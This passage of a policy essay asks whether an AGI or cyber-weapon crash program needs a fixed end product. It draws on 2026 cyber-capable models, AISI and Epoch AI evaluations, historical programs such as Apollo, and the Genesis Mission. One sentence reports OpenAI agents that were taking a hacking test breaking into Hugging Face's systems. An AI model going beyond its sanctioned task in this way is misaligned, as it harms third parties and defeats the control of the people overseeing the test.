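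Companies already have commercial reasons to want the abilities that trigger their own warnings. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI sees sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. In November the company launched GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for research on software flaws (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*). Customers will pay for many of the abilities beyond the Critical threshold, but this doesn't show that OpenAI trained Astra to cross it.

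### Was Mythos Preview a finish line?

Anthropic had made a similar decision in April 2026, when it withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because of its hacking ability. It gave selected organizations access through a program called Project Glasswing so they could secure their own software. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

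When Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, it looked more like a cyber wonder weapon than any other model had. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence two months later. It considered finding flaws and exploiting them separately, since an attacker has to do both. On an index that combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. On that trend, a model this good would have appeared around November 2026.

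The improvement in finding flaws was less clear. In May, 21 large organizations reported serious flaws at more than three times their 2025 rate, but Project Glasswing had also sharply increased spending on the search. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of data-transfer software, and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws mattered.

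The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that the length of hacking tasks models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months before April. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks on company networks, but it finished the harder one in only 3 of 10 attempts. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz argued that the model was roughly on trend after accounting for its larger size, but had still crossed a threshold at which AI's hacking skills became "quite scary".

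Neither Mythos Preview nor Astra was an end product, however. Anthropic released a modestly stronger model, Mythos 5, in June. OpenAI wrote that the models after Astra "will demand more of us".

### How soon others followed

GPT-5.5 appeared in the same month as Mythos Preview and was about three months ahead of Epoch AI's trend, so Anthropic's lead over its closest American rival was probably a few months. In June the Chinese security company 360 unveiled what it called China's version of Mythos (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils “China's version of Mythos”*), but independent tests that summer still showed a large gap between Chinese and American models. In a joint British and American evaluation, the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while leading American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack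 ability, study shows*). Kimi K3 did not complete a full exploit on any of 41 tasks, while the leading American models did so on 20, according to The Decoder.

The gap was smaller by autumn. The Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August, at first for trusted partners, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). In September Anthropic said the model's hacking abilities were in the same class as those of Mythos, according to Ahmed's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (2026). If so, a Chinese company had matched the restricted model in a little over four months. The security firm Irregular was more reserved, finding that GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, a record for an openly available model but still behind the leading models, according to AsiaOne's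 *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

These results fit AISI's broader estimate in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which found that the best openly available models in mid-2026 performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. AISI describes this gap as time for defenders to prepare.

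### What defenders did with the time

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that about 50 project partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software by late May. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. In June, Anthropic extended access to roughly 150 more organizations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

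Fixing flaws took much longer than finding them. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. It estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes. The standard 90-day period before disclosure was also still running, so the number of fixes was bound to rise.

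In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws and objected that the public had to take Anthropic's data on trust. The security company VulnCheck later found that Anthropic's public records did not add up to the 421 fixes it claimed after five months. Defenders clearly found many real flaws, but it is harder to say how much safer they became before similar models reached other people.

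Defenders can also use AI during an attack. In July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a hacking test broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face fended them off with considerable effort, partly by using openly available models. An attacker with the best AI may therefore face a defender whose AI is only slightly worse.

### An advantage that others can remove

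The Trinity device released energy equal to about 20,000 tons of TNT, and nothing the Japanese government did could have lowered that number. Air defenses might have shot down the bomber, so the bomb's military value did depend partly on the enemy. But a hacking system has no measure like explosive yield that is independent of the enemy, because breaking into a computer depends as much on that computer as on the attacker.

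Suppose a "splendid" first strike has to disable 100 separate military sites, and the attacker's system has a 99 percent chance of success at each. The chance of disabling all of them is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent. If the defender improves its security and the chance at each site falls to 95 percent, the chance of complete success falls to about 0.6 percent, even though the attacker's system is as capable as before.

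Real sites would not be independent in this way. If all 100 used the same software, a single flaw might give access to every site, but a single update could then block the attacker from all of them. The attacker might not learn about the update until the attack failed. AISI's simulated networks also had no active defenders, and AISI says its results do not show how well models would do against defended real-world systems.

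A government's goals would partly conflict if it wanted both strong defenses and a cyber weapon. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, Chinese users who install the update get the same protection as American ones. The government could keep some flaws secret for its own use, but its citizens would remain exposed to anyone else who found them, and rivals' models are now finding flaws.

### Could a short lead make itself permanent?

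Advocates of a race can reply that a temporary advantage is enough if the country that holds it uses it to stop anyone from catching up. That country might disable its rival's data centers, or threaten to, and demand that the rival end its AI program. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei's hope that democracies could turn military superiority into an "eternal 1991", referring to the year the Soviet Union collapsed and left the United States without an equal.

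This reply is logically sound, but it describes an operation as well as a system. The leader would have to attack or threaten a nuclear-armed country, and it could never rehearse the attack under real conditions. The rival might restart its damaged AI program within months or years, so the leader would have to keep watching and perhaps attack again. The United States had a four-year monopoly on the atomic bomb and did not use it to stop the Soviet Union from building one. A future government might choose differently, especially if it had a superintelligence that could find a safer way to disarm its rival. The cyber capabilities of 2026 were nowhere near that, since Chinese models were only months behind and China's nuclear forces do not depend on having the best AI.

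### The four tests for a cyber weapon

A ministry could write a more precise specification for a cyber weapon than for AGI. It could name the type of network, the time allowed and the amount of human help. But the specification would also have to describe the enemy's defenses, which the ministry knows only partly and which the enemy can change while the contractor is building the weapon.

A project that targets a military or cyber capability instead of general intelligence may not be much narrower. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model whose strength in cybersecurity is "a direct result of that broader capability". GPT-6 Cyber also began as a general model. The cheapest way to get a narrow capability might therefore be to build or buy a broadly capable AI system and adapt it.

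An acceptance test is feasible. An examiner could build a copy of the target network, staff it with defenders and use flaws that no developer had seen. Passing would be good evidence that the system worked against that copy on that day, but the ministry would need to repeat the test as defenses improved.

A project to carry out a single operation, such as shutting down one air-defense network on the night of a raid, ends when the operation does. A project to build a lasting ability to get into a rival's networks has no such stopping point, because a government would have to maintain that ability for as long as the rival kept changing its software.

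How soon a finished system is useful depends on who uses it. An attacker could benefit within hours if it struck before the target's defenses changed, and in that respect a cyber weapon is like the bomb. A defender benefits only after programmers have written fixes and thousands of organizations have installed them, so much of the work remains after the model is finished.

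## Does a crash program need a fixed end product?

The critics' first premise, that a crash program needs a fixed end product, is about governments more than AI. If it is false, Congress could fund an AGI program without settling what AGI is. The atomic bomb project alone cannot test the premise, because one success with a clear goal is consistent with almost any theory of why programs succeed. But governments have since run other large technical programs, some with the bomb or the Moon landing explicitly in mind, and some had much more definite goals than others.

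### Seven programs

| Program | Stated goal | What counted as done | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo (US, 1961–1972) | Land a man on the Moon and return him safely before 1970 | The crew's return | Apollo 11 did it in July 1969 |
| Human Genome Project (international, 1990–2003) | Read the roughly 3 billion letters of human DNA within 15 years | Nearly all of the gene-containing regions, with at most one error per 10,000 letters | Scientists finished two years early |
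| Operation Warp Speed (US, 2020–2021) | 300 million doses of a safe, effective Covid-19 vaccine, the first by January 2021 | Regulators' approval for emergency use, then delivery | Two vaccines passed in December 2020; deliveries reached 300 million in spring 2021 |
| War on cancer (US, from 1971) | Conquer cancer | Nobody defined it | The death rate rose until 1991, then fell by about a third |
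| Strategic Defense Initiative (US, 1983–1993) | Make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete" | From 1985, a defense that could survive attack and was cheaper to expand than the missiles it faced | The Pentagon spent about $30 billion and deployed no shield |
| Strategic Computing (US, 1983–1993) | Machine intelligence, applied to a driverless vehicle, a pilot's assistant and naval battle planning | Staged demonstrations, with no test for machine intelligence itself | Advances in parallel computing and speech recognition, but no general machine intelligence |
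| Fifth Generation (Japan, 1982–1992) | Computers that could reason, converse and translate | A speed of 100 million to 1 billion logical steps a second, with no equivalent for conversation | Prototypes reached the lower speed but found few users |

Apollo had the clearest goal, and as with the bomb, the goal was set while the method was still undecided. In May 1961 President Kennedy asked the country to commit itself to "landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely to the Earth" before the decade was out. NASA did not decide until the following year to send a small landing craft down from lunar orbit instead of landing the whole ship.

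Apollo also had a stopping point. The last crew left the Moon in December 1972, and NASA had already canceled three later landings. Arms Control Wonk (2012) puts the cost at $25.4 billion in the dollars of the time, an expense Kennedy's advisers repeatedly said neither security nor science could justify. The main benefit was prestige, which came with the landing. People were less sure what else the landing had achieved, and Logsdon, in *The Apollo Decision and Its Lessons for Policy-Makers*, expected them to debate its significance "for some time to come".

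The leaders of the Human Genome Project had to decide for themselves what counted as finished. When they declared the work complete in April 2003, about 8 percent of the genome was still missing, mostly repetitive stretches that the machines of the time could not read. Another group of scientists did not fill in the rest until 2022. The earlier cutoff was reasonable because progress was measured on a single scale, the number of letters read correctly, and everybody could see how much was left. A committee setting a similar cutoff for AGI would have to decide how much weight to give different abilities, such as memory and mathematics, before it could say how much was missing.

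Operation Warp Speed is a good modern example of paying for several approaches at once. The US government backed six vaccines that used three technologies, and paid for manufacturing before anyone knew which would work. In June 2020, months before the results, regulators said they would expect a vaccine to be at least 50 percent effective. The first two to pass were about 95 percent effective. But officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million Americans by the end of December, and only about 3 million had received a dose by then.

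President Nixon wanted to fight cancer with "the same kind of concentrated effort that split the atom" and took man to the Moon. But cancer is more than a hundred diseases with different causes, so no single cure could end it. The war on cancer paid for much of the genetics behind later treatments, although a good part of the eventual fall in deaths came from people smoking less. It was fairly successful as a long-term research program, but it lacked the single end point that Apollo had.

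The Strategic Defense Initiative's goal of making missiles obsolete sounded definite, but whether missiles are obsolete depends on what the enemy builds next. In 1985 the presidential adviser Paul Nitze proposed a sensible test, which was whether adding to the defense would cost less than adding enough missiles to overwhelm it. Nobody showed that a shield in space could pass this test. Some admirers credit the program with putting pressure on the Soviet leadership, but historians dispute this, and it was not the stated goal.

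The two computing programs are the closest to an AGI project and the hardest to classify. Strategic Computing, run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, set dated goals for its vehicle. The vehicle could eventually follow a test road and slowly cross some open ground. Japan's engineers reported reaching their lower speed target, but by then ordinary computers had become so fast and cheap that few customers wanted a special machine for reasoning.

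The Japanese project had also committed early to logic programming, in which people write down facts and rules and the computer draws conclusions from them. AI later advanced mainly by learning from data. The failures of the 1980s are therefore weak evidence about how hard AGI is now, but they are a reason not to write a method into the specification. A contract signed in 2026 that required today's kind of model could become outdated in the same way.

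### What seven cases can show

On a simple reading of the table, the three programs with clear goals succeeded and the four with vaguer goals fell short. If three of the seven programs had succeeded at random, the chance that they would be the three with clear goals would be 1 in 35, or about 3 percent.

The strength of this evidence depends on how the programs are labeled. The Fifth Generation project had a numerical speed target, and if that makes its goal clear, the figure rises to 4 in 35, or about 11 percent. If Strategic Computing's dated demonstrations also count, the figure rises to 10 in 35, or about 29 percent. The seven programs are also not a random sample. They are famous, partly because of how they ended, and people who know that Apollo worked may be more likely to judge its goal clear.

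A clear goal may also be a sign that a problem was ready to solve, rather than the reason it was solved. Kennedy had opposed a crewed space program as a senator, according to *On President Kennedy, the Space Race, legacies and politics* (2011), an anniversary post on the forum MetaFilter. In April 1961, after the Soviet Union put the first man in orbit, he asked for a space program "which promises dramatic results in which we could win". The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun replied that the United States had an excellent chance of landing a crew on the Moon first, since the Soviet Union would also need a rocket about ten times as powerful as any it had. Kennedy chose the Moon landing because experts had told him it was achievable.

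Much the same is true of the other successes. Scientists had been reading short stretches of DNA since the 1970s, and vaccine researchers had studied related coronaviruses for years before Covid-19. Both groups could state precise goals because they already understood a good deal about how to reach them.

When engineers lack that understanding, a clear goal doesn't help much. Between 1946 and 1961 the United States spent about $1 billion trying to build a nuclear-powered bomber. The goal was clear, but engineers never found a practical way to protect the crew from radiation without making the aircraft too heavy, and no plane ever flew on nuclear power. Kennedy canceled the program two months before he proposed the Moon landing.

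Open-ended programs can succeed too. Federal agencies supported computer science for decades without a final product in view, and one result was the network that grew into the internet. But this was steady funding, whereas a crash program pays for competing approaches at the same time, which makes sense only if somebody can compare them. Regulators could judge six vaccines by one standard, and Groves could run three uranium plants because they all made the same material. Without a shared test, paying for several approaches is ordinary research funding. That may be worthwhile, but officials cannot tell which approach to speed up or when to stop paying for the others.

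The critics' premise is therefore too broad when applied to large government programs in general, but fairly convincing for crash programs. This conclusion is based more on how parallel funding works than on the seven cases.

### The Moon and the ghetto

After 1969 many people asked why a country that could land men on the Moon could not solve the problems of its poor city neighborhoods. The economist Richard Nelson took up the question in his 1977 book *The Moon and the Ghetto*. Part of the answer is political, because people who agree about reaching the Moon may disagree about what to do for the poor. Another part is that societies have learned much more about some problems than others. In *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited*, Nelson (2011) contrasts great advances against disease with "little progress" in how people educate children.

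Nelson (2002), in *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How*, described the growth of know-how as the main force behind two centuries of rising living standards. A set of slides, *The Uneven Evolution of Human Know-how*, notes that businesses have become much better at managing inventories than at choosing mergers, and that people can manage a computer system better than an economy. Differences in funding explain some of this unevenness, but progress is also harder in some fields, partly because the science behind them is weaker, and a government cannot change that by announcing a mission.

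In 2008 Nelson and the science policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz turned this into advice in the journal *Nature*. Hill, in *Three rules for technological fixes*, lists their conditions for research to have a large effect on a social problem:

1. The technology must itself contain most of the link between cause and effect.
2. People must be able to judge its effects by fairly uncontroversial criteria.
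3. The research should improve a standardized technical core that already exists.

Vaccines satisfy all three. ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* explains that vaccines are reliable because they deal with almost all the variables that matter, whereas no comparably effective technology exists for teaching children to read. A good reading lesson depends on the teacher, the class and the school. In climate policy, Sarewitz and Nelson favored machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air, because these machines do the same job anywhere and their owners can measure the result.

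AGI does best on the third of these rules, because developers already have a standard way of training large models and can keep improving it. It does badly on the second, because experts still disagree about what would count as success. The atomic bomb did worse than AGI on the third rule in 1942, when scientists knew the physics but had no working weapon to improve, so a project can succeed without meeting every rule. Sarewitz and Nelson were writing about social problems, though, not weapons.

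How well AGI meets the first rule depends on what the government wants it for, because a system can do nearly all the work of proving a theorem but only part of the work of making people healthier.

Mowery, Nelson and Martin made a related argument in their 2010 article *Technology policy and global warming*, responding to the many calls for a Manhattan or Apollo project for clean energy. They pointed out that in both programs federal agencies designed and ran the work, and the government was effectively the only customer. It could pay almost any price for a bomb or a Moon rocket. But millions of households and companies in many countries have to adopt clean energy, most of them with their own money, so it has to be affordable and suit very different conditions. They thought US programs in agriculture, medical research and information technology were better models, because these had supported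 both research and the use of its results over a long period.

Like the bomb, a hacking system for one military command would have a single customer. But AI that makes the whole economy more productive has about as many customers as clean energy does, and defining AGI precisely would not reduce that number.

### An Apollo program for AI

Other writers accept that AI needs a national effort and object only to using the Manhattan Project as the model. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Matt Chessen, a former US diplomat, and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, propose an Apollo-style program instead. They estimate that the bomb project and Apollo each cost about 0.4 percent of US economic output a year, equivalent to roughly $100 billion a year today.

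They reject the Manhattan model mainly because of its secrecy. They argue that people adopt technologies they trust, and that a secret military project would make AI look sinister. Their example is nuclear power, which by their count has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years but lost public trust because people associated it with weapons and feared radiation. They also say AGI will be valuable in countless fields, like a general-purpose technology, and reject the idea that it is a "wonder weapon" whose mere existence brings victory.

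Chessen and Martell's program has seven parts. It would spread AI through society, develop practical uses such as health care and cyber defense, and fund technical approaches that companies neglect. It would also support safety and security research, build up national data, expand energy production, and conduct diplomacy to keep competition with China from escalating. Funding neglected approaches would guard against repeating Japan's mistake in the 1980s of betting on one kind of computing.

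Apollo supports some of this. NASA was a civilian agency that worked largely in public, and it showed that a democracy could run an enormous technical project without hiding it. Apollo also trained people and created technologies with other uses. Martell's mother earned a mathematics degree in 1962 with help from a related scholarship. Despite NASA's openness, polls in the 1960s regularly found that many Americans thought the government spent too much on space.

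But Apollo's wider benefits were by-products of one specific job, and nothing in the seven-part program corresponds to the Moon landing. NASA's engineers could judge every rocket, spacesuit and computer by whether it helped get a crew to the Moon and back by the end of 1969. An official choosing between a data project and a safety project under Chessen and Martell's plan would have no such standard. They say the country needs AGI that is trustworthy, reflects American values, broadly benefits Americans and strengthens security, but they propose no test for any of these.

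Their choice of examples adds to the difficulty. The first practical use they list is personalized education, and teaching is Nelson's standard example of a field where know-how advances slowly. AI tutors may change that, but a program judged on tutoring would be taking on one of the hardest problems available. They also warn that a Manhattan-style race would favor China, which builds power plants and data centers quickly. Yet their own program would rapidly expand the energy supply so that the United States can lead in AGI, which would put the country in much the same race.

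In their article, they briefly mention a better precedent when they suggest an AI version of agricultural extension offices. Since 1914, the federal government and the states have paid advisers to show farmers how to use new methods. The service has no end product, and it belongs to the agricultural tradition that Mowery, Nelson and Martin recommended. But it is much less exciting than a Moon landing, which may make it harder to persuade Congress to spend $100 billion a year.

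### Spreading AI instead

Some analysts also reject the Moon landing as a model. *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, says AI has no clear endpoint like a nuclear weapon or a Moon landing. Like Horowitz and Kahn, it prioritizes wide use of AI over building the best models.

RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) proposes a national strategy based on this idea. It describes US security circles as picturing a sprint that the first country to introduce AGI will win within a few years, and argues that they are preparing for the wrong race. It recommends an "AI diffusion marathon" instead, where diffusion means the spread of a technology into everyday use. The metaphor isn't ideal, since the strategy calls for something closer to ongoing effort than to a race with an exact finish line.

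A later RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), combines the two races. It accepts that there is a sprint to build the most advanced systems but adds a longer contest over net benefits, meaning the gains from AI minus the costs of accidents, misuse and disruption. Suppose one country gains $100 billion from AI and loses $60 billion to accidents and fraud, while another gains only $70 billion but loses $10 billion. The second country is ahead, with a net benefit of $60 billion against $40 billion. On this view, safety measures are partly a way of competing, because they reduce a country's losses.

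Even a program to spread a technology can have a clear end point if officials define the task narrowly enough. In 1935, when the federal government set up an agency to bring electricity to the countryside, about one American farm in ten had power. By the mid-1950s, more than nine in ten did. Connecting farms was a task that could be completed, even though electricity itself had no end product. An AI equivalent might be to give every rural clinic a reliable diagnostic assistant. Inspectors could count the clinics that had one, but they would also have to check whether anybody used it and whether patients did better.

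These strategies have more historical support than a race to AGI, but they do not address the fear that a rival may soon build a superintelligence that nobody can resist.

### The Genesis Mission

The US government has compared a different kind of program to the Manhattan Project. On November 24, 2025, President Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, a national effort to use AI for scientific research. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025) reports that officials also compared the mission to Apollo and that the order committed no money.

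The Genesis Mission order requires the Department of Energy to build a shared platform of supercomputers, scientific data and AI models for researchers to use. It never mentions AGI, so it is not the program the U.S.-China Commission had asked for. The order gave the department 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days to try to demonstrate the platform on at least one. *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* (Zhang, 2026) reported that the department published 26 challenges in February. Officials must review the list and report to the president every year, but the order sets no condition for finishing the mission.

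The mission does have a headline goal, which its director, Darío Gil, described as doubling the "productivity and impact" of American research and development within a decade. That would take growth of about 7 percent a year, but it is unclear what should be measured. Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026) calls the possible measures of progress "myriad". The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) gives the aim as doubling research *output*, which a laboratory could do without becoming more productive if it hired twice as many scientists and made twice as many discoveries. AI also makes it easy to write papers, so the number of publications could double while the number of useful discoveries hardly changed.

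For some individual challenges, it is much easier to check whether they have been met, such as developing a quantum computer that corrects its own errors well enough to be useful for science. Others, such as finding the root causes of chronic disease, are as open-ended as the war on cancer. The mission is therefore a collection of projects under a general aim that has no deliverable, although some of the projects do.

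In July 2026 the White House announced more than $5 billion in commitments from over 15 agencies. On the same day the Department of Energy selected its first 278 Genesis Mission projects, including 168 led by universities and 87 by national laboratories. These projects account for only a small part of the $5 billion, since MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects* puts their research funding at about $293 million. Selection did not guarantee funding, because the department could still cancel negotiations, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026).

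By October the total was 297 projects, and the department had started calling the technology "Super Intelligence". In the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), Gil says research teams have "already demonstrated what is possible" with it. The projects include a simulation of a fusion machine and a tool for designing enzymes. Aschenbrenner uses the same word for something far more ambitious, so a law that funded "superintelligence" without defining it could pay for almost anything.

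Gil discussed the mission's first year in interviews in November. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that companies had pledged $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other support, and that about 70 organizations had joined the mission's consortium. Gil called the mission "a decade-long endeavor" and said a lack of funding limited its scale. Both chambers of Congress had rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft allowed at most about $468 million for work related to the mission. That is less than half a percent of the $100 billion a year that Chessen and Martell associate with a program on the scale of Apollo.

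The mission also competes with other research for money. In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026), AIP asked Gil about concerns over the rest of the department's science budget. One year is too short to judge a ten-year goal, and most of the figures so far cover money, partners and projects, not discoveries. In its design, the Genesis Mission looks more like the long-running research programs Mowery, Nelson and Martin preferred than like the project in its founding order.

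### Government control without a product

Advocates of a government AGI project can reply that their argument doesn't depend on a definable end product. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner bases much of his case on security, chain of command and safety, none of which requires anyone to say when AGI is finished.

He argues that no company can protect its models from a determined Chinese spying effort. That would take strict vetting and constant monitoring of researchers, and physical protection for data centers, much of which only a government can provide. He writes that "in some sense, security alone is sufficient" to make a government project necessary.

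On command, he argues that a company in control of superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. He points out that private firms make parts for nuclear weapons but are not allowed to possess a complete one. He would require Senate confirmation for the project's key officials. On safety, he imagines leaders who see ambiguous warning signs in a new system just as they learn that China has stolen the current one. They must decide whether to delay the next training run by three months. He thinks competing companies would be tempted to press on, while a single project could use part of its lead to be careful.

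This is the strongest case for government involvement, because it would hold even if AI kept improving forever. The 1946 law that created the Atomic Energy Commission is a good precedent. The commission went on making bombs, but Congress set it up largely to settle who would control atomic materials, plants and secrets, which didn't require a final product.

However, the reply does not justify a crash program. Guarding AI systems does not require a trillion-dollar computing cluster or a rush to build something first, and it is just as compatible with slowing development. Aschenbrenner also wants speed, and his list of tasks for the project's leader begins with "to build AGI, and to build it fast". To justify that speed, he still has to show that a particular level of AI is worth reaching before anybody else.

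It also moves the problem of definition from the end of the program to the beginning. Officials would have to decide which systems were dangerous enough to take over, and when, instead of deciding when AGI was complete. A false alarm could lead them to seize an ordinary software company. A crude rule would be to take control of any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, but developers would have a reason to stay just below the limit, and better methods would keep making smaller models more capable. Aschenbrenner says only that earlier would be better, ideally a couple of years before AI progress becomes explosive.

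These reasons also don't show that the government has to run the project. Federal inspectors could enforce security rules at private laboratories, and intelligence agencies could help vet the staff. Aschenbrenner thinks regulation would be too slow for a crisis that changes every week, which is plausible, but he admits he is "not confident" a government project would be competent. Chessen and Martell add that secret, centralized development would itself concentrate power. Aschenbrenner answers that courts, laws and elections have restrained governments for centuries, while the special governance arrangements of AI companies failed their first test.

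An emergency project with no end product also has no natural date for giving up its powers. The Army gave up the atomic program at the start of 1947 because Congress required it to by law. A law creating an AI project could expire every two or three years unless Congress renewed it, so officials would have to show each time that the danger still justified their control.
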